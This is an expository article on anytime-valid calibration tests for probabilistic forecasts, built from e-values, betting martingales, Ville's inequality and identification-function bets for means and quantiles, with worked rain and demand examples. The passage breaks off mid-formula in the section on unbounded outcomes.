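# Sequential e-value tests for the calibration of probabilistic forecasts

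## Calibration, and how to test it while forecasts keep arriving

A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for the possible outcomes of an uncertain event. A weather service may give tomorrow a 30% chance of rain. A bank may state the daily loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and a central bank may spread probability over a range of future inflation rates. Such forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities agree with what happens. For example, rain should fall on about 30 of every 100 days with a 30% forecast.

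Most long-established tests for calibration require the evaluator to choose the number of forecasts in advance and wait until all of them are in. But forecasts usually arrive daily or monthly, and the people who depend on them check the record as it grows and react when something seems off. Over the past few years, statisticians have developed tests that stay valid under this kind of monitoring. The evaluator bets against the forecaster at odds implied by the forecasts, and her accumulated winnings measure the evidence of miscalibration. She calculates these winnings by multiplying statistics called e-values.

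### Calibration and information

Nobody can judge calibration from a single forecast. If a forecast gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, the 30% may still have been exactly right. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) makes this point and adds that definitions of calibration differ in how strictly forecasts and outcomes must agree. Much of the difference depends on what the evaluator knows.

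Suppose that air pressure is low on half of all days, at random, and that it rains on 60% of the low-pressure days and never on the others. One forecaster has no barometer and says 30% every day, while another has a barometer and says 60% or 0%. Both are calibrated in the everyday sense, because it rains on 30% of the days when the first says 30% and on 60% of the days when the second says 60%. An evaluator who sees only past forecasts and past weather cannot fault either forecaster, but an evaluator who also has a barometer knows that the constant 30% is wrong every day.

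A forecast is calibrated relative to some information if it agrees with the conditional distribution of the outcome given that information, so a claim of calibration is complete only when it specifies the information. The more information is included, the harder the claim is to satisfy. In the strictest case, the forecast equals the conditional distribution of the outcome given everything available when the forecaster issued it. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) calls this an ideal forecast.

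A calibrated forecast can be far from ideal. In *Sequentially Valid Tests for Forecast Calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel consider a quantity that is normally distributed each day around the previous day's value, with standard deviation 1. Their forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between up and down, then issues an equal mixture of the correct distribution and the same distribution shifted one unit in that direction. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors cancel exactly over the coin tosses. The usual check evaluates each forecast's cumulative distribution function at the outcome and tests whether the resulting values are uniformly distributed. It finds no fault here, though someone who saw the coin tosses could detect the errors.

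Many forecasters publish only a summary of the distribution they have in mind, such as the mean, the median or the 99% quantile, which the outcome stays below with probability 0.99. Statisticians call such a summary a functional. A rain probability is also a functional, because it is the mean of a variable that equals 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones. A forecast of a functional is calibrated if it equals that functional of the outcome's conditional distribution, given some stated information. Tests of such forecasts use an identification function, whose expected value is zero exactly when the forecast is right. For the mean, this function can be the outcome minus the forecast.

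Calibration differs from overall quality, which forecasters usually measure with a proper scoring rule. This is a penalty for a probabilistic forecast whose expected value is smallest when the forecast is the true distribution. The squared error $(p-y)^2$ is an example, where $p$ is the stated probability of rain and $y$ is 1 or 0. If the true probability is $\pi$, the expected penalty is

$$\pi(1-p)^2+(1-\pi)p^2=\pi(1-\pi)+(p-\pi)^2,$$

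and the forecaster does best by stating $p=\pi$. The absolute error $|p-y|$ looks just as reasonable and is not proper. A forecaster who believes in a 30% chance of rain minimises her expected absolute error by saying 0%.

A proper score also rewards sharpness, meaning narrower distributions or probabilities nearer 0 and 1. In the barometer example, the constant forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.21 and her colleague has 0.12, though the record alone does not show either to be miscalibrated. A calibration test therefore does not show which of two forecasters is more useful.

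### Why a p-value fails under daily checks

The classical tool for testing calibration is the p-value, a statistic $P$ that, under the null hypothesis that the forecasts are calibrated, falls at or below any level $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If an evaluator fixes the number of forecasts in advance, computes $P$ once, and rejects calibration when $P\le 0.05$, she will reject a calibrated forecaster with probability at most 0.05.

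Arnold and colleagues describe a weather forecaster who has updated her prediction model and plans to check the new forecasts after a year. Halfway through, she notices a strong bias. A p-value from the first six months is not valid, because what she saw in the data determined the sample size. If she instead waits until the end of the year, the bias may change direction in the second half, and the forecasts may look calibrated over the full year. Grob and colleagues examined monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the Euro Area and Switzerland, and found that calibration failed in distinct episodes, which tests on the full sample often missed. Their Bayesian vector autoregressions, which predict several economic series jointly from their past values, were badly overconfident in the United States around the global financial crisis and in the Euro Area during the inflation surge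 after the pandemic.

Suppose an evaluator computes a p-value every day and rejects calibration as soon as one drops to 0.05. If the forecasts are calibrated, each p-value has a 5% chance of doing so, but the chance that at least one does is larger and grows with every look. For most standard tests it approaches 1, because the gap between forecast and observed frequencies, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, states that with unlimited data, stopping at the first p-value below $\alpha$ can make a false rejection certain.

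Repeated testing produces many false positives even in finite samples. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a comparison of two groups of pupils with no difference between them, and applied the rule $p<0.05$ at 100 looks between 10 and 1,000 pupils per group. The rule produced a false positive in 37.6% of runs, and in 19.5% by the time each group had 100 pupils. A single test at 1,000 per group rejected in 5.1%, close to the intended 5%. In simulated survey experiments with no true effect, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found a false positive rate of about 35% under continuous monitoring. These rates don't apply generally, because the inflation depends on the number and spacing of the looks. Neither simulation involves forecasts, but repeatedly testing a forecaster's record inflates false positives through the same mechanism.

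*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

The p-value also depends on the plan for collecting the data, and sometimes nobody knows the plan. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, give the example of eight coin tosses with seven heads, where the only tail came on the third toss. If the collector planned to toss eight times, the p-value for a fair coin is 0.035. If she planned to toss until she had five heads in a row, it is 0.078. The same tosses therefore lead to rejection at the 5% level under the first plan but not under the second.

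### E-values, wealth and Ville's inequality

An e-value is a non-negative statistic $E$ whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. A large e-value is evidence against the null, because a non-negative variable with mean at most 1 is rarely large.

For a rain forecast $p$ an e-value is easy to make. The evaluator names her own probability $q$ before the outcome, and sets

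$$E=\frac{q}{p}\ \text{ if it rains},\qquad E=\frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \text{ if it stays dry}.$$

If the forecast $p$ is right, the expected value is $p\cdot\frac{q}{p}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p}=1$. The same variable can be written as $1+\lambda(y-p)$, with the stake $\lambda=(q-p)/(p(1-p))$. If the true probability is instead $\pi$, the expected value is $1+\lambda(\pi-p)$, which exceeds 1 if $q$ and $\pi$ lie on the same side of $p$.

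Now let forecasts arrive one by one, each for the next outcome. Write $\mathcal F_{t-1}$ for everything the evaluator knows just before outcome $t$, including the forecast for it. The variables $E_1,E_2,\dots$ are sequential e-values if, under every distribution in the null hypothesis,

$$\mathbb E[E_t\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]\le 1\quad\text{for every } t.$$

The evaluator may use the whole past to choose $q_t$, but not outcome $t$. Statisticians call a quantity predictable if it is fixed before the outcome it applies to.

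Define the wealth $W_0=1$ and $W_t=E_1E_2\cdots E_t$. Since $W_{t-1}$ is already known at the start of round $t$, it comes out of the conditional expectation:

$$\mathbb E[W_t\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]=W_{t-1}\,\mathbb E[E_t\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]\le W_{t-1}.$$

Such a process is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, is no greater than its current value. A test supermartingale is non-negative, starts at 1 or less, and is a supermartingale under every distribution in the null hypothesis. The proof doesn't require the rounds to be independent, only that each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given the past.

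The bound on expected wealth also holds when the evaluator chooses when to stop. A stopping time $T$ is the round at which she stops, for any reason, as long as she uses only what she knows by then. If we replace every $E_t$ after the stop by 1, the wealth stays constant from then on. The evaluator knows by the end of round $t-1$ whether round $t$ will take place, so each factor, replaced or not, still has conditional expectation at most 1. The product of these factors up to round $n$ is $W_{\min(T,n)}$, and by the argument just made its expected value is at most 1. This is a form of the optional stopping theorem. Because wealth cannot be negative, letting $n$ grow without limit gives $\mathbb E[W_T]\le 1$, even if the evaluator might never stop.

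Ville's inequality follows in a line. Let $T$ be the first round in which the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, and drop from the expectation the cases where that has not happened by round $n$, which can only lower it:

$$1\ \ge\ \mathbb E[W_{\min(T,n)}]\ \ge\ \mathbb E\big[W_T\,\mathbf 1\{T\le n\}\big]\ \ge\ \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb P(T\le n).$$

Hence $\mathbb P(T\le n)\le\alpha$ for every $n$, and letting $n$ go to infinity gives

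$$\mathbb P\big(W_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some } t\big)\le\alpha.$$

If the forecasts are calibrated, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the record runs. The evaluator can therefore check the wealth every day and reject calibration the first time it reaches 20. A procedure with this guarantee at any stopping time is called anytime-valid.

The bound is usually a little loose. Wealth moves in jumps, so it tends to overshoot $1/\alpha$ when it crosses it, and any real study ends before some of the permitted false alarms could occur. In the simulation with pupils, the e-processes of *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* gave false positives in about 2% of runs, below the permitted 5%.

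Some null hypotheses are so broad that the only processes that are test supermartingales under all their distributions are constant or shrinking, which makes them useless for testing. In such cases we can use an e-process, which is a non-negative process whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every distribution in the null. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but the converse fails. Ramdas and colleagues picture an e-process as the smallest fortune among many games played side by side on the same outcomes, one against each distribution in the null. Ville's inequality also holds for e-processes, because its derivation used only $\mathbb E[W_{\min(T,n)}]\le1$. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) uses the word e-process more narrowly, only for supermartingales.

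### Betting against the forecaster

Ramdas and colleagues describe this as a game with three players. Forecaster announces probabilities, Skeptic buys a ticket for one unit of money, and Reality supplies the outcome, which determines the ticket's payoff of $E$ units. If the forecast is right, the ticket's expected payoff is at most its price, so Forecaster has no reason to refuse the sale. Skeptic begins with one unit and spends all her wealth on tickets in each round, so her wealth after $t$ rounds is $W_t$. She can risk as little as she likes by choosing tickets that pay close to one unit whatever the outcome.

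Because e-values are non-negative, Skeptic never bets on credit. Doubling the stake after each loss seems to beat a fair game only because it assumes unlimited money. Without credit, the chance of ever turning one unit into twenty in a fair game is at most one in twenty, by Ville's inequality.

In a worked example with five days of rain forecasts, Skeptic suspects that the service's probabilities are too low, so each day she names a higher one.

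| Day | Forecast $p$ | Skeptic's $q$ | Outcome | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | rain | 0.30/0.20 = 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | dry | 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | rain | 0.50/0.40 = 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | rain | 0.20/0.10 = 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | dry | 0.60/0.75 = 0.80 | 2.40 |

Each bet was fair at the service's own odds. On day 1, for instance, the factor would have been 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 without rain, so the expected factor under the service's forecast was 0.20 × 1.50 + 0.80 × 0.875 = 1. Skeptic has multiplied her money by 2.4, which is mild evidence against the service. Rejection at the 5% level requires a factor of 20, and three more days like day 4 would bring her only to 19.2.

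The reciprocal of an e-value is a p-value, because Markov's inequality gives $\mathbb P(1/E\le\alpha)=\mathbb P(E\ge1/\alpha)\le\alpha\,\mathbb E[E]\le\alpha$. After day 5 Skeptic can report the p-value 1/2.4 ≈ 0.42. She can even report 1/3 ≈ 0.33, from the peak on day 4, because Ville's inequality covers the maximum of the wealth as well as its current value. One over the running maximum is therefore an anytime-valid p-value. She cannot call the 3 her e-value on day 5, though, because the running maximum is not an e-process. She cannot go back and stop at the peak after it has passed.

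Ramdas and Wang use the same idea to explain why a p-value of 0.05 is weaker evidence than an e-value of 20. For each $r$, a ticket that pays $1/r$ if the p-value $P$ is at most $r$ is a fair bet when bought in advance. But $1/P$ is the payoff of the best ticket, chosen after $P$ is known.

E-values can be combined when several evaluators watch one forecaster, or when one evaluator suspects several kinds of miscalibration. An average of e-values, with weights that don't depend on the data, is an e-value even if the e-values depend on each other, because expectations add. Their product is an e-value if they are independent, or if each has mean at most 1 under the null hypothesis given the ones before it. E-values from two bets on the same outcome should not be multiplied. If $E$ is 2 or 0 with equal chance, its mean is 1, but $E\times E$ is 4 or 0 and has mean 2.

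Taking the larger of two e-values also breaks the guarantee. Polson and colleagues have one bettor stake everything on heads and another stake everything on tails. After one toss of a fair coin, the richer bettor always has 2 units, which is no evidence about the coin. The average of their holdings is 1, as it should be.

The method is practical because e-values from successive periods can be multiplied. If one evaluator stops with an e-value of 2.4 and another finds that promising enough to test the next year's forecasts, the second evaluator multiplies 2.4 by the factors from the new data. The product remains valid even if she would not have continued after a less promising result. P-values have no such simple rule, because whether the second study exists depends on the result of the first. Likewise, for the coin that gave seven heads in eight tosses, a bettor who put 0.75 on heads at every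 toss ends with $2^8\times0.75^7\times0.25\approx8.5$, whatever plan the collector had for stopping.

The ideas behind these tests are old. In 1939 Jean Ville introduced test martingales and proved the inequality now named after him, in a thesis on the foundations of probability. Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis in the 1940s with a test that follows a likelihood ratio until it crosses an upper or a lower boundary. Ramdas and Wang show how much data this can save. To tell a fair coin from one with a 60% chance of heads, with both error rates at 5%, the best fixed-sample test takes 280 tosses, while Wald's test takes about 139 on average. Philip Dawid's prequential approach of 1984 brought the sequential idea to forecasting by judging a forecasting system on the forecasts it actually issued and the outcomes that followed. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk reformulated probability theory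 in terms of betting games in books published in 2001 and 2019. The term "e-value" dates from around 2020, when several groups that had used different names settled on it.

### What a rejection means, and what low wealth means

The evaluator rejects at the 5% level when her wealth reaches 20. If the forecasts had been calibrated in every round, relative to the information named in the null hypothesis, her wealth would have had at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. So either a rare event has occurred or the forecasts were miscalibrated in at least one round.

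A rejection at the 5% level does not mean that the forecaster has a 5% chance of being calibrated, because that probability would depend on a prior. Nor does it show how large the miscalibration is or whether it persists. The null hypothesis covers the whole record, so the rejection can stand even if the forecaster was badly miscalibrated for only one winter and has since improved. The path of the wealth can help show when the miscalibration occurred, since the wealth rises in periods when the bets paid off. Grob and colleagues use it to date the failures of their inflation models.

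The verdict also depends on the information the evaluator uses to bet. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day, an evaluator who bets using a barometer will soon have strong evidence against the forecasts. But that evidence refutes only calibration relative to air pressure, which the forecaster may never have claimed. The guarantee also holds only if the records are honest. Ramdas and Wang note that it fails if someone has deleted the first few unfavourable outcomes or reported the best of several batches.

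We can conclude much less from low wealth. An evaluator who never bets keeps a wealth of exactly 1, however bad the forecasts are. One who stakes everything on a single outcome and loses stays at zero, because every later factor multiplies zero. Most often, though, low wealth means that the bets went the wrong way. Suppose that a service says 50% every day, and that rain falls on 80 of 200 days. A sceptic who bet throughout on a 60% chance of rain has $1.2^{80}\times0.8^{120}$, or about 0.000005 units left. A sceptic who bet on 40% has $0.8^{80}\times1.2^{120}\approx56$ and rejects easily. An evaluator who split her money equally between the two strategies at the start would hold 28 and would also reject.

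Polson and colleagues state that, for independent outcomes from a fixed distribution, the bettor's wealth shrinks in the long run whenever the bettor's alternative is further from the truth than the forecast is, as measured by relative entropy. The wealth can therefore fall towards zero even when the forecast is false.

Even with good bets, an e-process can miss a real difference when there is too little data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* simulated a real difference between groups of pupils, and the e-processes detected it in 17% to 21% of runs by 200 pupils per group, while a fixed-sample test planned for that sample size detected it in 52%. E-processes lose some power because they let the evaluator look at the results at any time, though how much they lose depends on how the evaluator bets.

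Wald's test does have a lower boundary, at which the experimenter accepts the null hypothesis. She can do that because she has named a single alternative, such as a 60% chance of heads, and a very small likelihood ratio is evidence against that alternative. A forecaster can be miscalibrated in infinitely many ways, such as only on some days, or too high in winter and too low in summer. So a sceptic who has lost her money has evidence only against the particular fault she bet on.

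## Tests built from scoring functions and identification functions

The factor in the rain example, $1+\lambda(y-p)$, was fair because $y-p$ is an identification function for the probability of rain. A sceptic can bet similarly against a forecast of any other functional that has an identification function. Statisticians have known for decades which functionals have one. Casgrain, Larsson and Ziegel (2023), in *Sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales*, showed how to build test supermartingales from these functions and from the related scoring functions.

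### Elicitable and identifiable functionals

Write $x$ for the forecast, $y$ for the outcome and $\Gamma(P)$ for the functional of a distribution $P$ that the forecaster is supposed to state. A scoring function $s(x,y)$ gives the penalty for forecast $x$ when the outcome is $y$. It is strictly consistent for the functional if, for every distribution $P$ under consideration, the expected penalty $\mathbb E_P[s(x,Y)]$ is smallest only at $x=\Gamma(P)$. A functional with such a scoring function is elicitable. Proper scoring rules apply the same idea to forecasts of a whole distribution. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, point out that any comparison of forecasters needs this property, because without it a lower score need not mean a better forecast.

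A functional $\Gamma$ is identifiable if it has an identification function $m(x,y)$, meaning that $\mathbb E_P[m(x,Y)]=0$ exactly when $x=\Gamma(P)$. The most common functionals have both a scoring function and an identification function.

| Functional | Score $s(x,y)$ | Identification function $m(x,y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\tfrac12(x-y)^2$ | $x-y$ |
| $\tau$-quantile | $(\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}-\tau)(x-y)$ | $\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}-\tau$ |
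| $\tau$-expectile | $\tfrac12\lvert\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}-\tau\rvert(x-y)^2$ | $\lvert\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}-\tau\rvert(x-y)$ |

Here $\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}$ equals 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise. For the quantile, the expected value of $m$ is $\mathbb P(Y\le x)-\tau$, which is zero when the outcome has probability $\tau$ of being at or below $x$. The expectile, like the mean, balances the distances to outcomes above it against the distances to those below, but it weights distances above by $\tau$ and distances below by $1-\tau$, so it equals the mean when $\tau=\tfrac12$.

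Each identification function in the table is the derivative of the score beside it with respect to $x$. For the mean, this is $x-y$, whereas the rain bet used the outcome minus the forecast, $y-x$. Reversing the sign of $m$ reverses the sign of the stake but doesn't change the hypothesis.

Some functionals have neither an identification function nor a strictly consistent scoring function. Suppose that $m$ identifies a functional, and that two distributions share the value $x$. Then $m(x,Y)$ has mean zero under both, and hence under any mixture of them, so the mixture must also have the value $x$. The variance fails this requirement. An outcome certain to be 0 and an outcome certain to be 1 both have variance 0, but a fair coin that chooses between them gives a variance of $\tfrac14$. The same argument rules out a strictly consistent score. However, the mean and the standard deviation are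 identifiable together. If $x_1$ is the stated mean and $x_2$ the stated standard deviation, both components of $(x_1-y,\;x_1^2+x_2^2-y^2)$ have mean zero exactly when both statements are right, and Casgrain and colleagues use this pair to test the two at once. Expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a quantile, is likewise testable only together with that quantile.

The mean has infinitely many strictly consistent scores. Any strictly convex function $\varphi$ gives one, $\varphi(y)-\varphi(x)-\varphi'(x)(y-x)$, and squared error is an example. Identification functions vary much less, because under mild conditions any two for the same functional differ only by a multiplier that depends on the forecast. The sceptic knows the forecast when she bets, so she can absorb the multiplier into her stake.

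### Calibration as a martingale

Casgrain and colleagues begin with a single fixed value $x$. Their null hypothesis is that, in every round, $x$ is the functional of the conditional distribution of $Y_t$ given the past. With an identification function, this means that

$$\mathbb E[m(x,Y_t)\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]=0\quad\text{for every } t,$$

or equivalently that the running sum $\sum_{i\le t}m(x,Y_i)$ is a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given the past, is its current value.

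With a scoring function, the value $x$ is right if no rival value $x'$ has a lower expected score, so that

$$\mathbb E[s(x,Y_t)-s(x',Y_t)\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]\le 0\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ and every } t.$$

The running sum of score differences is then a supermartingale for every rival. Conversely, if all those sums are supermartingales, $x$ minimises the expected score in every round and is therefore the functional.

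The second version requires the expected score difference to be finite, a weaker condition than a finite expected score. For example, a Cauchy distribution has a median, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and the expected absolute error of any forecast is infinite. The absolute errors of two forecasts never differ by more than the distance between the forecasts, however, so the expected difference is finite.

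Real forecasters issue a new number $x_t$ in every round. The argument survives with one condition, that the forecast is predictable. Given $\mathcal F_{t-1}$, the number $x_t$ is then a known constant. We can therefore apply the definition of the identification function to the conditional distribution of $Y_t$ with $x_t$ in place of $x$. The forecast is right in round $t$ exactly when

$$\mathbb E[m(x_t,Y_t)\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]=0,$$

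and it is right in every round exactly when $\sum_{i\le t}m(x_i,Y_i)$ is a martingale.

How the forecaster arrived at $x_t$ does not matter. She may switch models halfway through or raise her forecasts after a bad week. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) gives the full proof for quantile forecasts, without assuming independent outcomes or a stable environment. The condition fails if the archive holds forecasts that someone revised while the outcome was unfolding, such as a forecast of the day's highest temperature that the weather service updated at three in the afternoon.

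### Score bets and identification bets

The two versions of the hypothesis lead to two kinds of bet. To make a score bet, the sceptic names a rival forecast $x'_t$ before the outcome and multiplies her wealth by

$$1+s(x_t,Y_t)-s(x'_t,Y_t).$$

If $x_t$ is right, the score difference has mean at most zero, so the factor has mean at most 1. The factor must also be nonnegative, so the difference must be at least $-1$. The sceptic can scale a bounded score difference to meet this bound, because multiplying a score by a positive constant leaves it strictly consistent.

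To make an identification bet, she names a stake $\lambda_t$ and multiplies her wealth by

$$1+\lambda_t\,m(x_t,Y_t),$$

which has mean exactly 1 if the forecast is right. The stake has limits because the factor may not be negative. For a quantile, $m$ takes only the values $1-\tau$ and $-\tau$, which gives

$$-\frac1{1-\tau}\le\lambda_t\le\frac1\tau.$$

For the 90% quantile, the stake can lie anywhere from $-10$ to $1.11$. For the mean of an outcome that always lies between $a$ and $b$, the limits are $-1/(x_t-a)$ and $1/(b-x_t)$, which depend on the forecast. If a company forecasts an average market share of 0.25, the limits are $-4$ and $1.33$. In both cases, a negative stake gains when the outcome exceeds the forecast. The sceptic may lose everything in one round if she stakes at either limit, so Casgrain and colleagues keep the stake strictly between them.

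All three scores in the table are convex in the forecast, and for a convex score the identification bet is at least as good as the score bet in every round, whatever the outcome. A convex function lies on or above its tangent lines, so

$$s(x',y)\ \ge\ s(x,y)+(x'-x)\,m(x,y).$$

Rearranging and adding 1 to both sides gives

$$1+s(x,y)-s(x',y)\ \le\ 1+(x-x')\,m(x,y).$$

The right-hand side is the identification bet with stake $\lambda=x-x'$. This stake is within the limits, because the right-hand side is at least as large as the left-hand side, which is non-negative for every outcome. So a sceptic who would name the rival $x'$ can place this stake instead, and she will have at least as much money whatever the outcomes.

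For the mean, the gap between the two bets is easy to see:

$$\tfrac12(x-y)^2-\tfrac12(x'-y)^2=(x-x')(x-y)-\tfrac12(x-x')^2.$$

For the mean, with forecast $x$ and rival forecast $x'$, the payoff of the score bet is that of the identification bet minus $\tfrac12(x-x')^2$, whatever the outcome. For a quantile, the two bets have the same payoff unless the outcome falls between the forecast and its rival.

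### A 90% quantile that covers 80%

Suppose that a wholesaler receives a forecast of the 90% quantile of demand every day, and that demand in fact stays at or below the forecast on only 80% of days, independently from day to day. The identification function equals $0.1$ on a hit, when demand stays at or below the forecast, and $-0.9$ on a miss. With a constant stake $\lambda$ the sceptic's growth rate is

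$$g(\lambda)=0.8\log(1+0.1\lambda)+0.2\log(1-0.9\lambda).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.08/(1+0.1\lambda)=0.18/(1-0.9\lambda)$, so $\lambda=-10/9\approx-1.11$. At this stake each miss doubles her wealth and each hit multiplies it by 0.889. These factors are the likelihood ratios $0.2/0.1$ and $0.8/0.9$, the true probability of each event divided by the forecaster's. For this purpose, a 90% quantile forecast $x_t$ is the same as always forecasting a 90% probability that the outcome does not exceed $x_t$.

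The growth rate at the best stake is about 0.0444. Since $\log 20\approx3.00$, the expected log wealth reaches the threshold after about 67 forecasts. Individual records vary widely, because the log wealth after 67 forecasts has a standard deviation of about 2.7. With 14 misses the sceptic holds 32 units, with 13 she holds 14, and with 10 she holds only 1.2. Against a calibrated forecaster, who would miss about 7 times, she would hold 0.11.

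A sceptic who stakes too much can lose money even when she is right about the fault. At $\lambda=-3$ the factors are 3.7 and 0.7 and the growth rate is about $-0.024$, so her wealth shrinks. In practice she does not know that the true coverage is 80% and has to learn the stake from earlier rounds. Casgrain and colleagues do this with online optimisation algorithms that have guarantees on long-run growth.

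A score bet does much worse here. Let demand be uniform between 0 and 1, so the correct 90% quantile is 0.9, and let the forecaster say 0.8 every day. The natural rival is 0.9. With the score scaled by a constant $c$, the sceptic loses $0.01c$ of her wealth when demand is at most 0.8, gains $0.09c$ when it exceeds 0.9, and gets $(y-0.81)c$ when demand $y$ is between those values. The best scale, about 6.5, gives a growth rate of 0.0143, so she needs about 210 forecasts instead of the 67 she needs with the identification bet. She would do better to name a rival just above 0.8 and scale the score up accordingly. As the rival approaches the forecast, with the product of scale and distance held constant, her bet turns into the identification bet.

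### What a quantile test can use

One can show briefly that, for a quantile forecast on its own, no statistic can beat both kinds of bet, even one that takes account of how far demand exceeded the forecast.

Let $e(y)$ be any e-value for the hypothesis that $\mathbb P(Y\le x)=\tau$. Choose any outcome $y_1\le x$ and any outcome $y_2>x$. The distribution that gives probability $\tau$ to $y_1$ and $1-\tau$ to $y_2$ satisfies the hypothesis, so

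$$\tau\,e(y_1)+(1-\tau)\,e(y_2)\le1.$$

This holds for every such pair, so $\tau A+(1-\tau)B\le1$, where $A$ is the least upper bound of $e$ over hits and $B$ is the least upper bound over misses. The identification bet with stake $\lambda=(1-B)/\tau$ pays $B$ on every miss and $(1-(1-\tau)B)/\tau\ge A$ on every hit. It therefore pays at least as much as $e$ on every outcome.

Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2025), in *Testing hypotheses generated by constraints*, proved the general result. Take a null hypothesis made up of all distributions under which certain functions $g_1,\dots,g_d$ have a mean of at most zero. To demand a mean of exactly zero, include both a function and its negative. Then every e-value for a single observation is at most

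$$1+\pi_1g_1+\dots+\pi_dg_d$$

for some non-negative weights $\pi_i$, apart from outcomes that are impossible under every distribution in the null. With $m$ and $-m$ as the constraints, this is the identification bet. The result covers scores that are not convex, as well as statistics that nobody has thought of yet. It does not describe every process that a sceptic could build over many rounds.

The theorem also implies that an auditor testing a bank's 99% loss quantile gains nothing from recording how far a loss exceeded it. To use the size of the excess, the auditor needs a narrower null hypothesis, such as one that specifies the whole distribution or both the quantile and the expected shortfall.

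Discrete outcomes need extra care. Suppose that a shop sells none of a certain spare part on 95% of days. The 90% quantile of its sales is 0, and a forecaster who says 0 is right. But sales stay at or below the forecast on 95% of days, and a sceptic who bets on too many hits will grow rich at the expense of a correct forecast. As Antonov and colleagues explain, the proper condition for a quantile is

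$$\mathbb P(Y_t<x_t\mid\mathcal F_{t-1})\le\tau\le\mathbb P(Y_t\le x_t\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}).$$

They test whether $x_t$ is a $\tau$-quantile of $Y_t$ by averaging two one-sided wealth processes. The first uses stakes of at most zero on $\mathbf 1\{Y_t\le x_t\}-\tau$, so its expected gain is positive only if $Y_t\le x_t$ has probability below $\tau$. The second uses stakes of at least zero on $\mathbf 1\{Y_t<x_t\}-\tau$, so its expected gain is positive only if $Y_t<x_t$ has probability above $\tau$. If the forecast is correct, neither process has a positive expected gain, so their average is a test supermartingale.

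The same restriction on the sign of the stake lets the sceptic test forecasters who claim only to be cautious. If a bank says its stated loss is at least the 99% quantile, the sceptic may use only negative stakes. To test a claim that the median lies in a range, say between 2 and 3, Casgrain and colleagues run a separate wealth process against every value in the range and report the smallest. This minimum is an e-process, because its expected value at any stopping time is at most that of the wealth against the true value.

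The sceptic can estimate the error, as well as detect it, by testing the forecast plus $c$ for each constant $c$ and keeping the constants for which her wealth has never exceeded $1/\alpha$. If the forecasts are off by the same amount every day, that amount stays in her set for the whole record with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

### Outcomes without bounds

The quantile test works even for unbounded outcomes because its identification function takes only two values. Testing forecasts of a mean is harder. If the outcome can be any real number, the factor $1+\lambda(x-y)$ is negative for some $y$ unless $\lambda=0$. Larsson and colleagues show that no other construction avoids this problem, because every e-value for the hypothesis that an unbounded outcome has a given mean is at most 1 for every outcome. Suppose a forecaster puts the mean at 4 and a thousand outcomes all land near 5. A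 distribution with mean 4 could easily have produced them if it also has a tiny chance of an enormous negative value, and no finite number of outcomes can rule that out.

When outcomes are bounded on only one side, the sceptic can bet in only one direction. Rainfall and insurance claims, for example, cannot be negative, so she can bet that their mean is higher than the forecast. At the largest allowed bet, $\lambda=-1/x$, her factor is $y/x$. She has no valid bet that the mean is lower, because a long dry spell is compatible with a high mean if rare storms bring very heavy rain.

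Another solution is to add an assumption to the null hypothesis, such as that the forecast errors have standard deviation at most $\sigma$. Let $z=(y-x)/\sigma$. Then $\tfrac12(1+z)^2$ is an e-value, since it is never negative and its mean under the null is $\tfrac12(1+\mathbb E[z^2])\le1$. Larsson and colleagues show that the best e-values for this null all have the form $1+az+b(z^2-1)$, with $a^2+(2b-1)^2\le1$.

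Casgrain and colleagues instead limit the tails with what they call a sub-$\psi$ condition. Let $D_t$ be the quantity the sceptic bets on, such as $x_t-Y_t$ or $Y_t-x_t$. She names in advance a convex function $\psi$ that is zero and flat at 0, and assumes that

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{u(D_t-\mathbb E[D_t\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}])}\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}\big]\le e^{\psi(u)}\quad\text{for } 0\le u<u_{\max}.$$

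If the forecast is right, $D_t$ has conditional mean zero, and $e^{uD_t-\psi(u)}$ has a mean of at most 1. This factor is always positive, so a single extreme outcome cannot ruin the construction. The most common choice is $\psi(u)=\sigma^2u^2/2$, which makes the tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The factor for a mean forecast is then

$$\exp\!\big(\lambda(x_t-Y_t)-\tfrac12\lambda^2\sigma^2\big),$$

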